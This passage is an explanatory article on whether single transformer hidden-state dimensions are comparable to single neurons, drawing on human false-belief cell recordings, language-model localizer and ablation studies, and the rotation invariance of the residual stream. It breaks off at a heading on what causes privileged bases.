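# Why a transformer dimension is not a neuron: privileged bases, superposition and unit selection

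## Cells, hidden states and the false-belief task

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. For each word or piece of a word in a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, updates that list layer by layer, and uses the final version to predict what comes next. Some researchers treat single numbers in this list as artificial counterparts of single nerve cells. One such comparison concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and believe. In *Single-neuronal predictions of others’ beliefs in humans*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021) reported cells in the human prefrontal cortex that respond differently to true and false beliefs. In *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023) reported a similar response in single hidden-state numbers. Judging the comparison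 requires some knowledge of how each study obtained its numbers.

### Recording a single cell

Nerve cells signal with spikes, which are very brief electrical pulses. A single-unit recording follows the spikes of one cell. Functional MRI, the usual way to study social reasoning in people, captures the activity of many thousands of cells at once (McGovern Institute, *neuroscientists identify individual neurons responsible for complex social reasoning in humans*, 2021).

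The electrode's tip sits in the space between cells and picks up voltage changes from all the tissue around it, so researchers have to work out afterwards which cell produced each spike. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga, 2015) describes the usual steps. A filter keeps the fast part of the signal, typically between 300 and 3,000 hertz, which contains the spikes of a few nearby cells and background noise from cells farther away. Software marks each moment when the voltage crosses a threshold, usually three to five times the estimated noise. The shape of a spike depends on the cell's branching, its ion channels, and its distance and orientation from the tip, so spikes from one cell tend to look alike. An algorithm therefore groups the spikes by shape, and each well-separated group counts as one unit.

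Spike timing helps check whether a group of spikes came from a single cell, because a cell that has just fired can't fire again until a short refractory period has passed. If many spikes in a group occur within about two milliseconds of each other, the group must include spikes from several cells, and researchers label it multi-unit activity. Separating the cells matters because neighbours can have different functions. Rey and colleagues note that adjacent cells in the human hippocampus fire to unrelated concepts.

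Jamali and colleagues made the 2021 recordings in patients who were awake during surgery to place a deep brain stimulator. They advanced five tungsten microelectrodes through the cortex in steps of 10 to 100 micrometres, waited four to five minutes to confirm that a signal was stable, and did not screen cells for their response to the task. They accepted a unit only if at least 99% of its spikes came two milliseconds or more apart. The main task yielded 212 units from 11 patients, about two per electrode in each session. They call these units "putative neurons", which is suitably cautious because sorting can go wrong, but whether a unit's spikes came from one cell is still a matter of fact.

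The researchers then analyse the firing rate, which is the number of spikes in a period divided by the length of that period. Jamali and colleagues used a one-second window that began 200 milliseconds after the start of a question. These rates are low. *Human brain local field potential recordings* shows a typical hippocampal unit that fired two to three times per second on average. A firing rate of zero means the cell is silent, and the rate cannot go any lower.

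### One layer of a transformer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The length of that vector, *d*, is the model's width. Falcon-40B, one of the models in the 2023 belief study, has a width of 8,192 and 60 layers, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023).

Each layer computes something from the token's vector and adds the result to the vector rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Each token has its own stream. The blocks inside the layers do all the processing, and the stream only carries their results from one block to the next.

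A standard layer contains two blocks. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with $x^{l-1}$ for a token's stream as it enters layer $l$, the layer computes

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}(X^{l-1}), \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

The attention block moves information between tokens, so its input, $X^{l-1}$, contains the streams of the current token and all earlier ones. Its many heads work in parallel. Each head gives every available token a weight, multiplies those tokens' streams by a learned matrix, and takes the weighted sum of the results. Another matrix maps this sum back to width *d*, and the head adds it to the current token's stream.

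The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) works on one token at a time:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns the stream into a longer list of weighted sums. The function $g$ then acts on each entry separately, and $W_{\text{out}}$ turns the list back into a vector of width *d* for the stream. In Falcon-40B, $g$ is the GELU, a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones to nearly zero.

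Real models depart from this in small ways. Most normalize the stream before each block, which the equations above leave out. Falcon-40B runs the two blocks in each layer in parallel, so both take the same input and add their output to the stream. Models of the Llama family multiply the output of $g$ by a second weighted sum before applying $W_{\text{out}}$. In all of these models, the blocks take their input from the stream through weight matrices and add their output back to it. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the prediction.

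### MLP neurons and residual-stream dimensions

There are two places in this layer where a researcher might look for something like a cell.

One is the list inside the MLP block, just after $g$ has acted. Each entry there is an MLP neuron. It has its own input weights, a column of $W_{\text{in}}$, which determine what it responds to. It also has its own output weights, a row of $W_{\text{out}}$, which determine what it adds to the stream when it is active. A model of width two is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the stream be (3, 4) and let a neuron have input weights (1, 1). The weighted sum is 7, and the GELU leaves it at 7. If the output weights are (0.5, −0.2), the neuron adds (3.5, −1.4), and the stream becomes (6.5, 2.6). With input weights of (−1, −1) the sum would have been −7, the GELU would have returned practically zero, and the neuron would have added next to nothing. An MLP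 neuron of this type thus has something like a silent state. (The extra multiplication in Llama-type models weakens the likeness, because the product can take either sign.)

The other place is the stream itself. A residual-stream dimension, or coordinate, is one of the *d* numbers in the running vector, such as the 3 in (3, 4). No function like $g$ acts on it there. It can be positive or negative, and zero is not a resting state. It has no input weights of its own. Its value is the corresponding entry of the token's initial vector plus whatever each block so far has added to that entry. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this decomposition as a formal proposition.

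Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. At that ratio, Falcon-40B has 32,768 neurons in each layer, so by layer 25 more than 800,000 neurons could have added to any given coordinate, along with the attention heads of 25 layers. That so many components write to so few dimensions is one reason to suspect superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions.

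Researchers use the word "neuron" for both things. Ferrando and colleagues reserve it for values that come straight after an elementwise nonlinearity and call the rest "units" or "dimensions". *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that the term can refer to a single dimension of any activation, but studies MLP neurons. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) and *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) both look for units that respond to grammatical sentences, using methods inspired by how neuroscientists locate language areas. The 2025 paper searches the residual stream in its main experiments. The 2026 paper looks inside the layers, including at the MLP values, which it describes as classical feed-forward neurons. Readers could easily assume that the "grammar units" in both papers are the same kind of object.

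### Bases and coordinates

A vector is an arrow with a length and a direction. Writing it as a list of numbers requires choosing a set of axes, called a basis. The numbers are the vector's coordinates in that basis.

The arrow (3, 4) from earlier has length 5, by Pythagoras. If we turn the axes so that the first one points along the arrow, the new axes are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) in the old coordinates. To find each new coordinate, we multiply the arrow by the matching new axis entry by entry and add the products. The first is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and the second is 3 × (−0.8) + 4 × 0.6 = 0. The same arrow is therefore (3, 4) in the old basis and (5, 0) in the new one. Turning the axes like this is called a rotation. It preserves every length and every angle between arrows, but it changes the individual coordinates because each new one is a weighted sum of the old ones.

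The rotation does not change the activation of the MLP neuron from the earlier example. Along the new axes, its input weights (1, 1) become (1.4, −0.2), and its weighted sum is 5 × 1.4 + 0 × (−0.2), which is still 7. The neuron's activation does not depend on the choice of axes for the stream, whereas the coordinates 3 and 4 do. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that rotating the whole stream in this way, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. However, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) later found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that training does single out some coordinates.

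The firing rates of 212 recorded brain cells also form a vector, which an analyst can rotate. But each original axis corresponds to a physical cell, which has a membrane and a location and fires whether or not anyone analyses it. A rotated axis is a weighted mixture of cells. It may be useful for analysis, but it can take negative values, unlike a firing rate, and it has no single location where an electrode could record it.

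### The jar and Tom

The false-belief task tests whether someone can say what a person believes when that belief no longer matches reality. In one of the stories that Jamali and colleagues played to their patients in 2021, you and Tom see a jar on a table. Tom leaves, and you move the jar to the cupboard. Where does Tom think the jar is? The right answer is the table, and to give it, the listener has to keep Tom's outdated belief separate from their own knowledge that the jar has moved.

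This is a false-belief trial. In the matching true-belief trial, you open the jar after Tom leaves but put it back where it was. The question and the right answer are the same in both trials, but Tom's belief is correct only in the second. If a cell fires differently during the two questions, the difference has to come from the story.

It need not come from Tom's belief, though. The jar moves in one story and stays in the other, so a cell that only registered a mismatch between past and present would also fire differently in the two. Jamali and colleagues therefore added stories about photographs. In one, you photograph the jar on the table, move the jar to the cupboard, and are then asked where it is in the picture. The picture is out of date, as Tom's belief was, but nobody holds a false belief. In another control, Tom watches the move through a window, so the jar changes place but his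 belief stays true. The researchers also gave 14 healthy volunteers only the questions, each with two possible answers. The volunteers chose correctly 52.4% of the time, no better than guessing, so the questions did not give the answers away.

In the 2023 study, Jamali and colleagues also gave the same stories to language models as text, each together with its question. They took the hidden state after every layer and averaged it over the tokens of the question. In each layer, this gave one number per dimension for each trial, just as the recordings gave one firing rate per cell. They then ran a rank test on each dimension to see whether its values differed between true-belief and false-belief trials. For Falcon-40B, this means 8,192 tests in each layer.

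Suppose that in the model of width two, the average hidden state on false-belief trials differs from the average on true-belief trials by (3, 4). Both dimensions then shift with Tom's belief. Along the turned axes, the same difference is (5, 0), so only the first dimension shifts. The result of a study that tests each dimension as if it were a cell therefore depends on the choice of axes.

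## The case for comparing single dimensions with single cells

Researchers who compare single dimensions with single cells argue mainly from experimental results. They start with the human recordings because these set the standard for a belief-selective unit.

### Belief-selective cells in the human cortex

In 2021, Jamali and colleagues tested how well each cell's firing rate predicted the type of trial. They used a Fisher discriminant, which finds the projection of the data that best separates two groups relative to the spread within each group. Because each cell has only one firing rate per trial, this amounts to choosing a cut-off rate and predicting "false belief" on one side and "true belief" on the other. They set the cut-off on 80% of the trials, tested it on the remaining 20%, and repeated this with 200 random splits. They then repeated the procedure with shuffled trial labels to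 estimate how accurate a cell unrelated to the task would appear by chance. A cell counted as selective if its accuracy fell in the top 2.5% of these chance results.

By this test, 42 of the 212 cells (20%) distinguished questions about another person's belief from questions about a physical record such as a photograph, and 49 (23%) distinguished false beliefs from true ones. As groups, the 42 cells reached 83% accuracy and the 49 reached 78%, where guessing would give 50%. The group accuracies call for some caution because the researchers assembled the groups after recording. Each session yielded only about 12 cells, so they matched trials of the same type across sessions and patients.

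The photograph stories tested whether the 49 cells had merely registered a change since the start of the story. Only 11 of the 49 also distinguished outdated photographs from accurate ones. Across all 212 cells, 46 did, so about 11 would be expected among the 49 if the two kinds of response were unrelated (49 × 46 / 212 ≈ 10.6). The researchers also trained the discriminant on the belief trials and applied it unchanged to the photograph trials. Its accuracy there was 50%, lower than it should have been if the cells tracked change in general.

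The cells also seemed to follow Tom's belief rather than the jar's position. A decoder using the 49 cells distinguished trials where Tom watches through the window from false-belief trials with 77% accuracy, almost the same as in the standard comparison. But an individual cell's accuracy on one comparison correlated only weakly with its accuracy on the other (r = 0.3).

As a further control, the researchers recorded 112 more cells in four other patients and added questions about the patients' own beliefs. For example, a patient might hear that a jar fell off the kitchen table after they left the room, and then be asked where they would expect to find it. Thirty of these cells separated other people's true and false beliefs, 31 separated the patient's own, and 10 did both. If the two kinds of response were unrelated, about eight cells would do both by chance. A discriminant trained on other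 people's beliefs reached 49% accuracy on the patients' own, which is chance level.

The selectivity also held for harder questions. In 32 cells from these four patients, decoding was about as accurate for questions such as where Mary thinks Tom will look as for simpler questions about one person's belief. The researchers could also recover some of a belief's content from the main recordings. They tried to predict four things about a trial: whether it concerned a belief, whether the belief was false, whether it was about an item's place or its identity, and what kind of item it was. The chance of getting all four right was 36%, against 6.25% for guessing.

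Patients' errors link the cells to behaviour. Using equal numbers of correct and incorrect trials, Jamali and colleagues decoded true versus false belief with 72% accuracy when patients answered correctly and 56% when they did not. Average firing rates did not differ between correct and incorrect trials, so a general lapse of attention is a less likely explanation. The cells' belief-related activity was therefore associated with successful reasoning about beliefs, but recordings alone can't show that it produced the right answers.

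In 2023 the researchers corrected the recording locations by mapping the electrode sites onto a standard brain model. The sites lay farther back and to the side than they had first estimated, and over a somewhat wider area. They covered the superior frontal gyrus and part of its border with the middle frontal gyrus. Imaging studies generally find theory-of-mind activity in front of these sites, so the cells probably came from near the regions identified by imaging or from outside them.

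The correction did not change the counts or the decoding results, but it weakens any claim that the cells belong to the theory-of-mind network known from brain imaging. The researchers offered a more favourable reading, in which these cells may be more central to performance on the task than the imaging regions are. They based it on the link between decoding and correct answers.

### The same stories in language models

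Jamali and colleagues extended the comparison to language models in 2023. They used models from four families, Falcon, LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-2, which they downloaded in July 2023. The largest had 40 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Far more capable models have since replaced these, so the study now matters mainly as the most direct attempt to compare dimensions with cells.

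The researchers lightly edited the human stories to make 76 trials, arranged in pairs. The two stories in a pair have about the same number of words. In one pair, Charles leaves his wallet on a store counter. In the false-belief story, the wallet falls on the floor before he comes back, and in the true-belief story nobody touches it. The question in both trials is where Charles will look for it.

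The researchers checked whether the models could do the task before looking inside them. They had each model continue a sentence about where Charles will look, and compared the scores of the two possible answers. Average accuracy was 68% on true beliefs but only 52% on false ones, where guessing gives 50%. The best model, a LLaMA with 33 billion parameters, reached 69% on false beliefs. Models with 7 billion parameters or fewer performed at or below chance, so only the larger models had much ability to explain.

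The test for each dimension was the Mann–Whitney U test. It puts a dimension's 76 values in order, adds up the ranks $R_1$ of one group of trials, and computes

$$U_1 = n_1 n_2 + \frac{n_1(n_1+1)}{2} - R_1,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of trials in the two groups, here 38 each. Suppose we compare every true-belief trial with every false-belief trial, which makes 38 × 38 = 1,444 comparisons. $U_1$ is the number of comparisons in which the second group has the higher value. If the dimension has nothing to do with belief, $U_1$ should be near 722, half of the total. To pass at the researchers' threshold of p < 0.05, one group has to have the higher value in roughly 63% of the comparisons. A dimension can therefore count as responsive while its values on the two kinds of trial overlap a great deal.

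In Falcon-40B, no dimension between the input and layer 8 passed. The share that passed then rose to a peak of 6.3% in layer 25, or about 516 of the 8,192 dimensions. In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, the share peaked at 5.6% in layer 19.

No dimensions respond at the input because the question's tokens are the same in both trials of a pair and enter the network as practically identical vectors. A difference can arise only after attention blocks bring in information from the story. In Falcon-40B this takes more than eight layers, which is a finding about the model rather than a consequence of the experiment's design.

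Jamali and colleagues scored each model by the percentage of responsive dimensions in its most responsive layer. The average was 3.9% for models with at least 12 billion parameters and 0.6% for models with 7 billion or fewer. They acknowledged that the human share, 23% of cells, is much higher. The human figure includes every cell recorded in the main task, while each model's figure comes from the best of its many layers. Some dimensions can also pass the 0.05 threshold by chance.

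The share of responsive dimensions also rose with accuracy on false-belief questions. An exponential curve fitted to this relation among models that performed above chance has an uncertain growth rate (6.1 ± 4.4).

To check whether the words alone could explain the result, they shuffled the words of each story and left the question intact. Significantly fewer dimensions passed the test in the large models (p = 0.002), but the change was not significant in the small models (p = 0.16), which had few responsive dimensions to begin with. Shuffling keeps the vocabulary but destroys the events of the story, so it controls for word frequency better than for other differences between the two stories.

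The researchers also tried to predict the trial type from all the dimensions of a layer at once. They trained a logistic regression, a classifier that weights each dimension and adds up the results, on 75% of the trials and tested it on the rest, keeping the two trials of a pair together. Averaged over 100 splits and all layers, accuracy was 75% in large models and 67% in small ones. Falcon-40B had the highest, at 81%. With shuffled stories, average accuracy fell to 55%. The small models mostly failed the false-belief questions, so their 67% accuracy suggests that a layer can contain information about the trial type that the model does not use to answer.

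The comparison across models, where better performers had more responsive dimensions, is stronger evidence for a link with behaviour than the comparison between correct and incorrect trials. In layer 25 of Falcon-40B, the selected dimensions differed more between true and false beliefs on trials that the regression classified correctly (0.60 standard deviations) than on trials it got wrong (0.25). Jamali and colleagues took this as a sign that the dimensions predict the model's performance. The result resembles the human finding on right and wrong answers, but a correct trial in the human study is one where the patient gave the right answer, while here it is one where the researchers' own classifier identified the trial type. The classifier will do best where the dimensions differ most.

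### Choosing units with a localizer

A second line of research borrows its method from brain imaging. The exact position of a functional region varies from person to person, so neuroscientists often find it with a localizer. They compare responses to two sets of stimuli that differ in how much they engage the ability of interest, and select whatever responds more to one set. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this method to 18 language models.

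For language, they used 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 non-words, all taken from an existing brain-imaging localizer. They recorded every dimension of the residual stream after every layer. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which gives 131,072 units. For each unit they computed Welch's *t*,

$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_S - \bar{a}_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/n_S + s_N^2/n_N}},$$

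where $\bar{a}_S$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are the unit's average values on sentences and non-words, $s_S^2$ and $s_N^2$ are the variances, and $n_S$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of stimuli. A high *t* means that the unit's values are reliably higher on sentences. The researchers ranked the units of the whole model by *t* and called the top 1% its language network. In the Llama model, this is about 1,311 units.

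This procedure differs usefully from the 2023 belief study because it takes only the most selective units in the model, rather than every unit that passes a threshold, and then tests them on new material. The main test was ablation, where the researchers disabled the selected units and measured what the model could no longer do. They ran it on ten of the models with three sets of language tasks, covering grammar and general language understanding. For comparison, they ablated equal numbers of random units from the rest of the model.

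The per-model scores that AlKhamissi and colleagues report average 73% for the intact models, 45% after ablation of the top 1% of language units, and 71% after ablation of random units. Ablating just the top 0.125%, about 164 units in the Llama model, lowered the average to 61%, while ablating random units had almost no effect. Removing the language units also damaged the models' writing. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", models without these units produced strings of nonsense, while models with random units ablated finished the familiar sentence in most of the examples.

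The language units also responded to new stimuli somewhat as the human language network does. Both responded most strongly to sentences and most weakly to scrambled non-words, with scrambled real words and grammatical nonsense in between. The units responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to ordinary language. They predicted brain activity in people reading sentences better than random units did, but only when few units were selected. These results make the language study the best evidence that choosing single dimensions by their selectivity can pick out something a model relies on.

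The method worked less well for theory of mind. The localizer for this network contrasts false-belief stories with stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. This corresponds to the contrast used to identify 42 human cells, not the contrast between true and false beliefs used to identify 49. The localizer also has only ten stories of each kind, which is enough to find the network in a person's brain but gives a noisy ranking of more than 100,000 units. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the selected theory-of-mind units were more scattered across the layers than the language units, and thought the small number of stories might be the reason.

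They ablated the top 1% of these units in ten models and tested the models on ToMi, a set of 620 short, automatically generated stories about people and moved objects. Each question offers two answers. The table gives accuracy on the 231 false-belief questions, taken from AlKhamissi and colleagues' per-model results.

| Model | Intact | Theory-of-mind units ablated | Random units ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
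| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 76.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 79.2% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 78.8% | 62.8% | 72.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 63.6% | 49.4% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.8% | 93.5% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8% | 77.1% | 46.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 50.7% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 50.2% | 49.8% | 52.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.8% | 20.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 9.5% | 16.9% |

In the first four models, ablating the selected units did clearly more harm than ablating random ones. In Phi-3.5-Mini, the two did equal harm. In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating random units did far more harm than ablating the selected ones, the opposite of what a specialized network would produce. Three other models were already at or below chance before ablation, so they had little false-belief ability to lose. A parallel test for demanding arithmetic gave similar results, with signs of specialization in three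 of ten models.

AlKhamissi and colleagues called the theory-of-mind findings inconsistent and suggested that theory-of-mind systems may be sparser in language models or harder to find. They noted that they tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters and used only one theory-of-mind benchmark.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the localizer in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They also treated each dimension after each layer as a unit, but replaced the 20 stories with 1,400 new ones covering false beliefs, intentions in conversation, moral judgement and economic games. In 20 models, they selected units on 90% of the stories and checked them on the other 10%, repeating this ten times. Units from the false-belief set usually remained selective in at least eight of the ten checks. Results were less stable under a stricter rule, which requires a unit to respond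 more to every kind of mental-state story than to every kind of control story, with five to seven successful checks. The larger set reduces part of the concern about noise, and Tsvilodub and colleagues also report ablation effects that the smaller set had not shown consistently.

Reliable selectivity can still be small, however. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports a similar belief-versus-photograph contrast in a model trained to organize its units spatially. Across 598 units, the average difference between the two conditions was statistically clear but only 0.15 standard deviations (d′ = 0.15). The model's language and multiple-demand regions were more selective.

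*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) extends the ablation tests to 11 language models and five models that also process images. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues instead look for specialization among MLP neurons. They find that social-reasoning tasks share more neurons with one another than with other kinds of task.

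### The argument for the comparison

Researchers gave people and language models nearly the same stories and found single neurons in the people and single hidden-state dimensions in the models whose activity depends on whether someone's belief is true. Jamali and colleagues call this "a striking resemblance" and treat the dimensions as the counterparts of neurons. They find it all the more surprising because people learn about other minds through years of social life, while the models learned from text alone.

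The percentage of responsive dimensions grows with model size, which is a large part of the case for the comparison. If responsive dimensions turned up only because researchers tested thousands of arbitrary numbers, there would be no obvious reason for the percentage to be several times higher in large models, or to correlate with the models' accuracy on false-belief questions. A defender of the comparison can add that neuroscientists don't know in advance which cells will matter either, or whether the brain stores a belief in single cells at all. They test the cells they can measure and see which ones respond. Most of the 212 human cells did not respond differently to true and false beliefs either, so a small share of responsive dimensions does not in itself undermine the comparison.

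Localizer studies test whether a model needs the selected units, which the belief comparison does not do. AlKhamissi and colleagues consider causal usefulness within a system a stricter standard of correspondence than merely resembling brain cells in response. Their method is also practical because it requires no additional training, and researchers can apply the same contrast to any model whose activations they can record. Removing a few hundred dimensions of the residual stream, chosen only by their response to sentences, does much more damage than removing a few hundred others. This would be hard to explain if the dimensions were useless as units.

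This last point is the strongest in the case, but it concerns language. For theory of mind, the same procedure gave the expected result in only four of ten models. The belief comparison therefore depends more on the 2023 study, whose method is close to the human one but not identical. The human cells had to predict held-out trials better than shuffled data would allow, while the dimensions had to pass a rank test on the full set of trials. The 2021 study also ran a rank test, as a secondary check at the stricter threshold of 0.025. The human result is persuasive in large part because of the controls with photographs, watching agents and the patient's own beliefs, and the 2023 analysis of single dimensions has no equivalent controls.

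Some further parallels are looser still. Jamali and colleagues liken the peak in the middle and upper layers to the location of theory-of-mind activity in the frontal, temporal and parietal cortex, away from the visual areas at the back of the brain. They also liken the run of neighbouring responsive layers to the dense connections between theory-of-mind regions. But neighbouring layers share the residual stream, so they tend to have similar contents whatever the model is doing.

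In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) list the 2023 result among the positive findings on theory of mind. They write that it could count as "suggestive evidence" that representations relevant to theory of mind emerge in language models in a way that mirrors neuronal activity.

Their review also distinguishes between matching human behaviour and matching human computation. A model matches behaviour if it draws the same conclusions about what people think, and computation if it reaches those conclusions by the same steps. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with multiplication, where a system could get every answer right from a stored table without ever multiplying. Selective units are more informative than right answers because they show that information about the trial type is present at a particular place inside the system,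 but they do not reveal the steps that produced it. When Jamali and colleagues conclude that brains and models have converged on a "similar mechanism of encoding", they are making a claim about computation from evidence about selectivity.

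## The case that residual-stream coordinates are arbitrary

The belief study and the localizer studies all test the coordinates in which a model's developers stored its residual stream. The mathematical objection to treating these coordinates as units is that rotating them, and adjusting the model's weights to match, leaves its outputs exactly the same but generally gives it different false-belief dimensions. Because the model works equally well with either set of dimensions, it is hard to regard either set as working parts of the model in the way that cells are parts of a brain.

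### Rotating the stream

Let $x$ be a token's stream, written as a row of $d$ numbers, and let $R$ be an orthogonal matrix, meaning $RR^\top = I$. Multiplying by $R$ rotates the stream, and multiplying by the transpose $R^\top$ undoes the rotation. We want to build a second model whose stream is $xR$ wherever the first model's is $x$.

A token's stream starts as a row of the embedding table $E$. Replacing $E$ with $ER$ makes every token start from a rotated vector.

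Each block then multiplies the stream by weight matrices that take input from it, such as $W_{\text{in}}$ in the MLP block. If we replace $W_{\text{in}}$ with $R^\top W_{\text{in}}$, the two rotations cancel:

$$(xR)(R^\top W_{\text{in}}) = x(RR^\top)W_{\text{in}} = xW_{\text{in}}.$$

The weighted sums are unchanged, so every MLP neuron has the same activation as before. The same replacement works in the attention block, where each head still gives each token the same attention weight and moves the same information.

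The block's output must also be rotated before it enters the stream, so we replace $W_{\text{out}}$ with $W_{\text{out}}R$. The block now adds $\text{MLP}(x)R$ to a stream of $xR$, and the sum is $(x + \text{MLP}(x))R$. A layer that receives a rotated copy of the original stream therefore passes on a rotated copy, and so does every layer after it. Finally, we replace $U$, the matrix that converts the final stream into token scores, with $R^\top U$. $R$ and $R^\top$ cancel, so every token gets its original score.

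The two models have the same architecture and number of parameters, and they give the same output for every text. $R$ could be any orthogonal matrix, so there are infinitely many such models, and the architecture gives no reason to treat one of them as the original. The same change doesn't work for the MLP neurons, because $g$ acts on each neuron separately and mixing them before $g$ would change the result.

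### Normalization

The derivation has left out normalization, the only step in a standard forward pass that depends noticeably on the choice of axes. Many current models use RMSNorm:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\text{rms}(x)}\,\text{diag}(\gamma), \qquad \text{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

The division is harmless because $\text{rms}(x)$ is the vector's length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. Rotation preserves length, so dividing and rotating give the same result in either order. The gains $\gamma$ are an obstacle because each coordinate has its own. For example, gains of 2 and 1 turn (3, 4) into (6, 4), and no pair of separate gains along rotated axes has the same effect.

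Multiplying by the gains and then by $W_{\text{in}}$ is the same as multiplying once by $\text{diag}(\gamma)W_{\text{in}}$. We can therefore store that product as the new weight matrix and set all the gains to 1, so that they no longer prevent the rotation. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) prepare trained models for rotation this way in *QuaRot*.

LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate, which turns (3, 5, 4) into (−1, 1, 0). This subtraction is linear, so we can move it into the neighbouring weights too. If we adjust the embeddings and the output weights so that every vector added to the stream has coordinates that average zero, the stream's coordinates also average zero, and the subtraction has no effect.

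Normalization restricts the change of axes to matrices that preserve length. Without it, any invertible matrix could replace $R$, with its inverse replacing $R^\top$, even if it stretched some directions and squeezed others.

### False beliefs and apples

A stream of width two shows what rotation does to selectivity. Suppose the first coordinate is 2 when a story contains a false belief and 0 otherwise. The second is 2 when the story mentions apples and 0 otherwise. We rotate the stream by 45 degrees with

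$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & 0.71 \\ -0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the next MLP block, a neuron with input weights (1, 0) detects false beliefs. After the rotation its input weights are (0.71, 0.71).

| Story | Original stream | Rotated stream | Neuron's weighted sum, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, no apples | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| False belief, no apples | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) | 2 |
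| True belief, apples | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) | 0 |
| False belief, apples | (2, 2) | (0, 2.83) | 2 |

A researcher who tested the original model would find one dimension for false beliefs and one for apples. In the rotated model, a false belief raises both coordinates by 1.41, with or without apples. Apples lower the first coordinate by 1.41 and raise the second by the same amount. Both dimensions are now polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Two dimensions respond to false beliefs instead of one, yet for every story, the neuron that detects false beliefs has the same weighted sum as before.

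A single rotated coordinate also doesn't reliably show which features the story contains. The first is 0 whether the story contains neither feature or both. The information about belief is still fully present, but recovering it requires both coordinates.

If nothing in training favoured the stored axes, a feature would lie in a random direction, and each coordinate would typically carry about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its strength. For Falcon-40B, which has a width of 8,192, that is about 1.1%. A representation of false belief would appear faintly in thousands of coordinates, and a selectivity test would pick out those where it was strongest or where other variation was smallest.

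### Outlier dimensions in trained models

The argument so far concerns what the architecture allows, and the main objection to it is that trained models do have special coordinates, which researchers call outlier dimensions. A few coordinates in the stream have values far larger than the rest, up to 20 times larger in results released by Tim Dettmers. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) follows two outlier dimensions through training in BERT, an older type of language model. One became important early and the other only after many more steps, and removing them made the model worse at a language task.

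This should not happen in a random basis, because a large feature would spread over many coordinates. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues investigated what breaks the symmetry, using a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of width 1,280. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such dimensions, or about 2% to 5% of the stream.

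The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used a measure that needs no threshold. Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token's stream, with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of its $d$ coordinates, it is

$$\text{Kurt}(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i \left(\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4.$$

The fourth power makes kurtosis very sensitive to extreme values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and some papers subtract 3 and report excess kurtosis. If 1,279 coordinates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the last coordinate is 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

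The expected kurtosis in a random basis is 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. The standard way to draw a random direction is to draw every coordinate from the same normal distribution and rescale the result to length 1. If each feature lies in a random direction, it adds a normally distributed number to each coordinate of the stream, and the sum of these numbers is also normally distributed. In the example above, a random rotation would spread the value of 20 over all 1,280 coordinates, at roughly 0.56 each, and the kurtosis would fall back to about 3.

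Elhage and colleagues averaged the kurtosis over many tokens and found it far above 3 in the stored basis. After they randomly rotated the same stream, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3. The stored basis is therefore privileged, meaning that something in the architecture or the training treats it differently from a rotated one. As they point out, a kurtosis of 3 would not have ruled out a privileged basis, because features whose strengths are normally distributed could lie exactly along the axes and still give 3.

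### Looking for the cause

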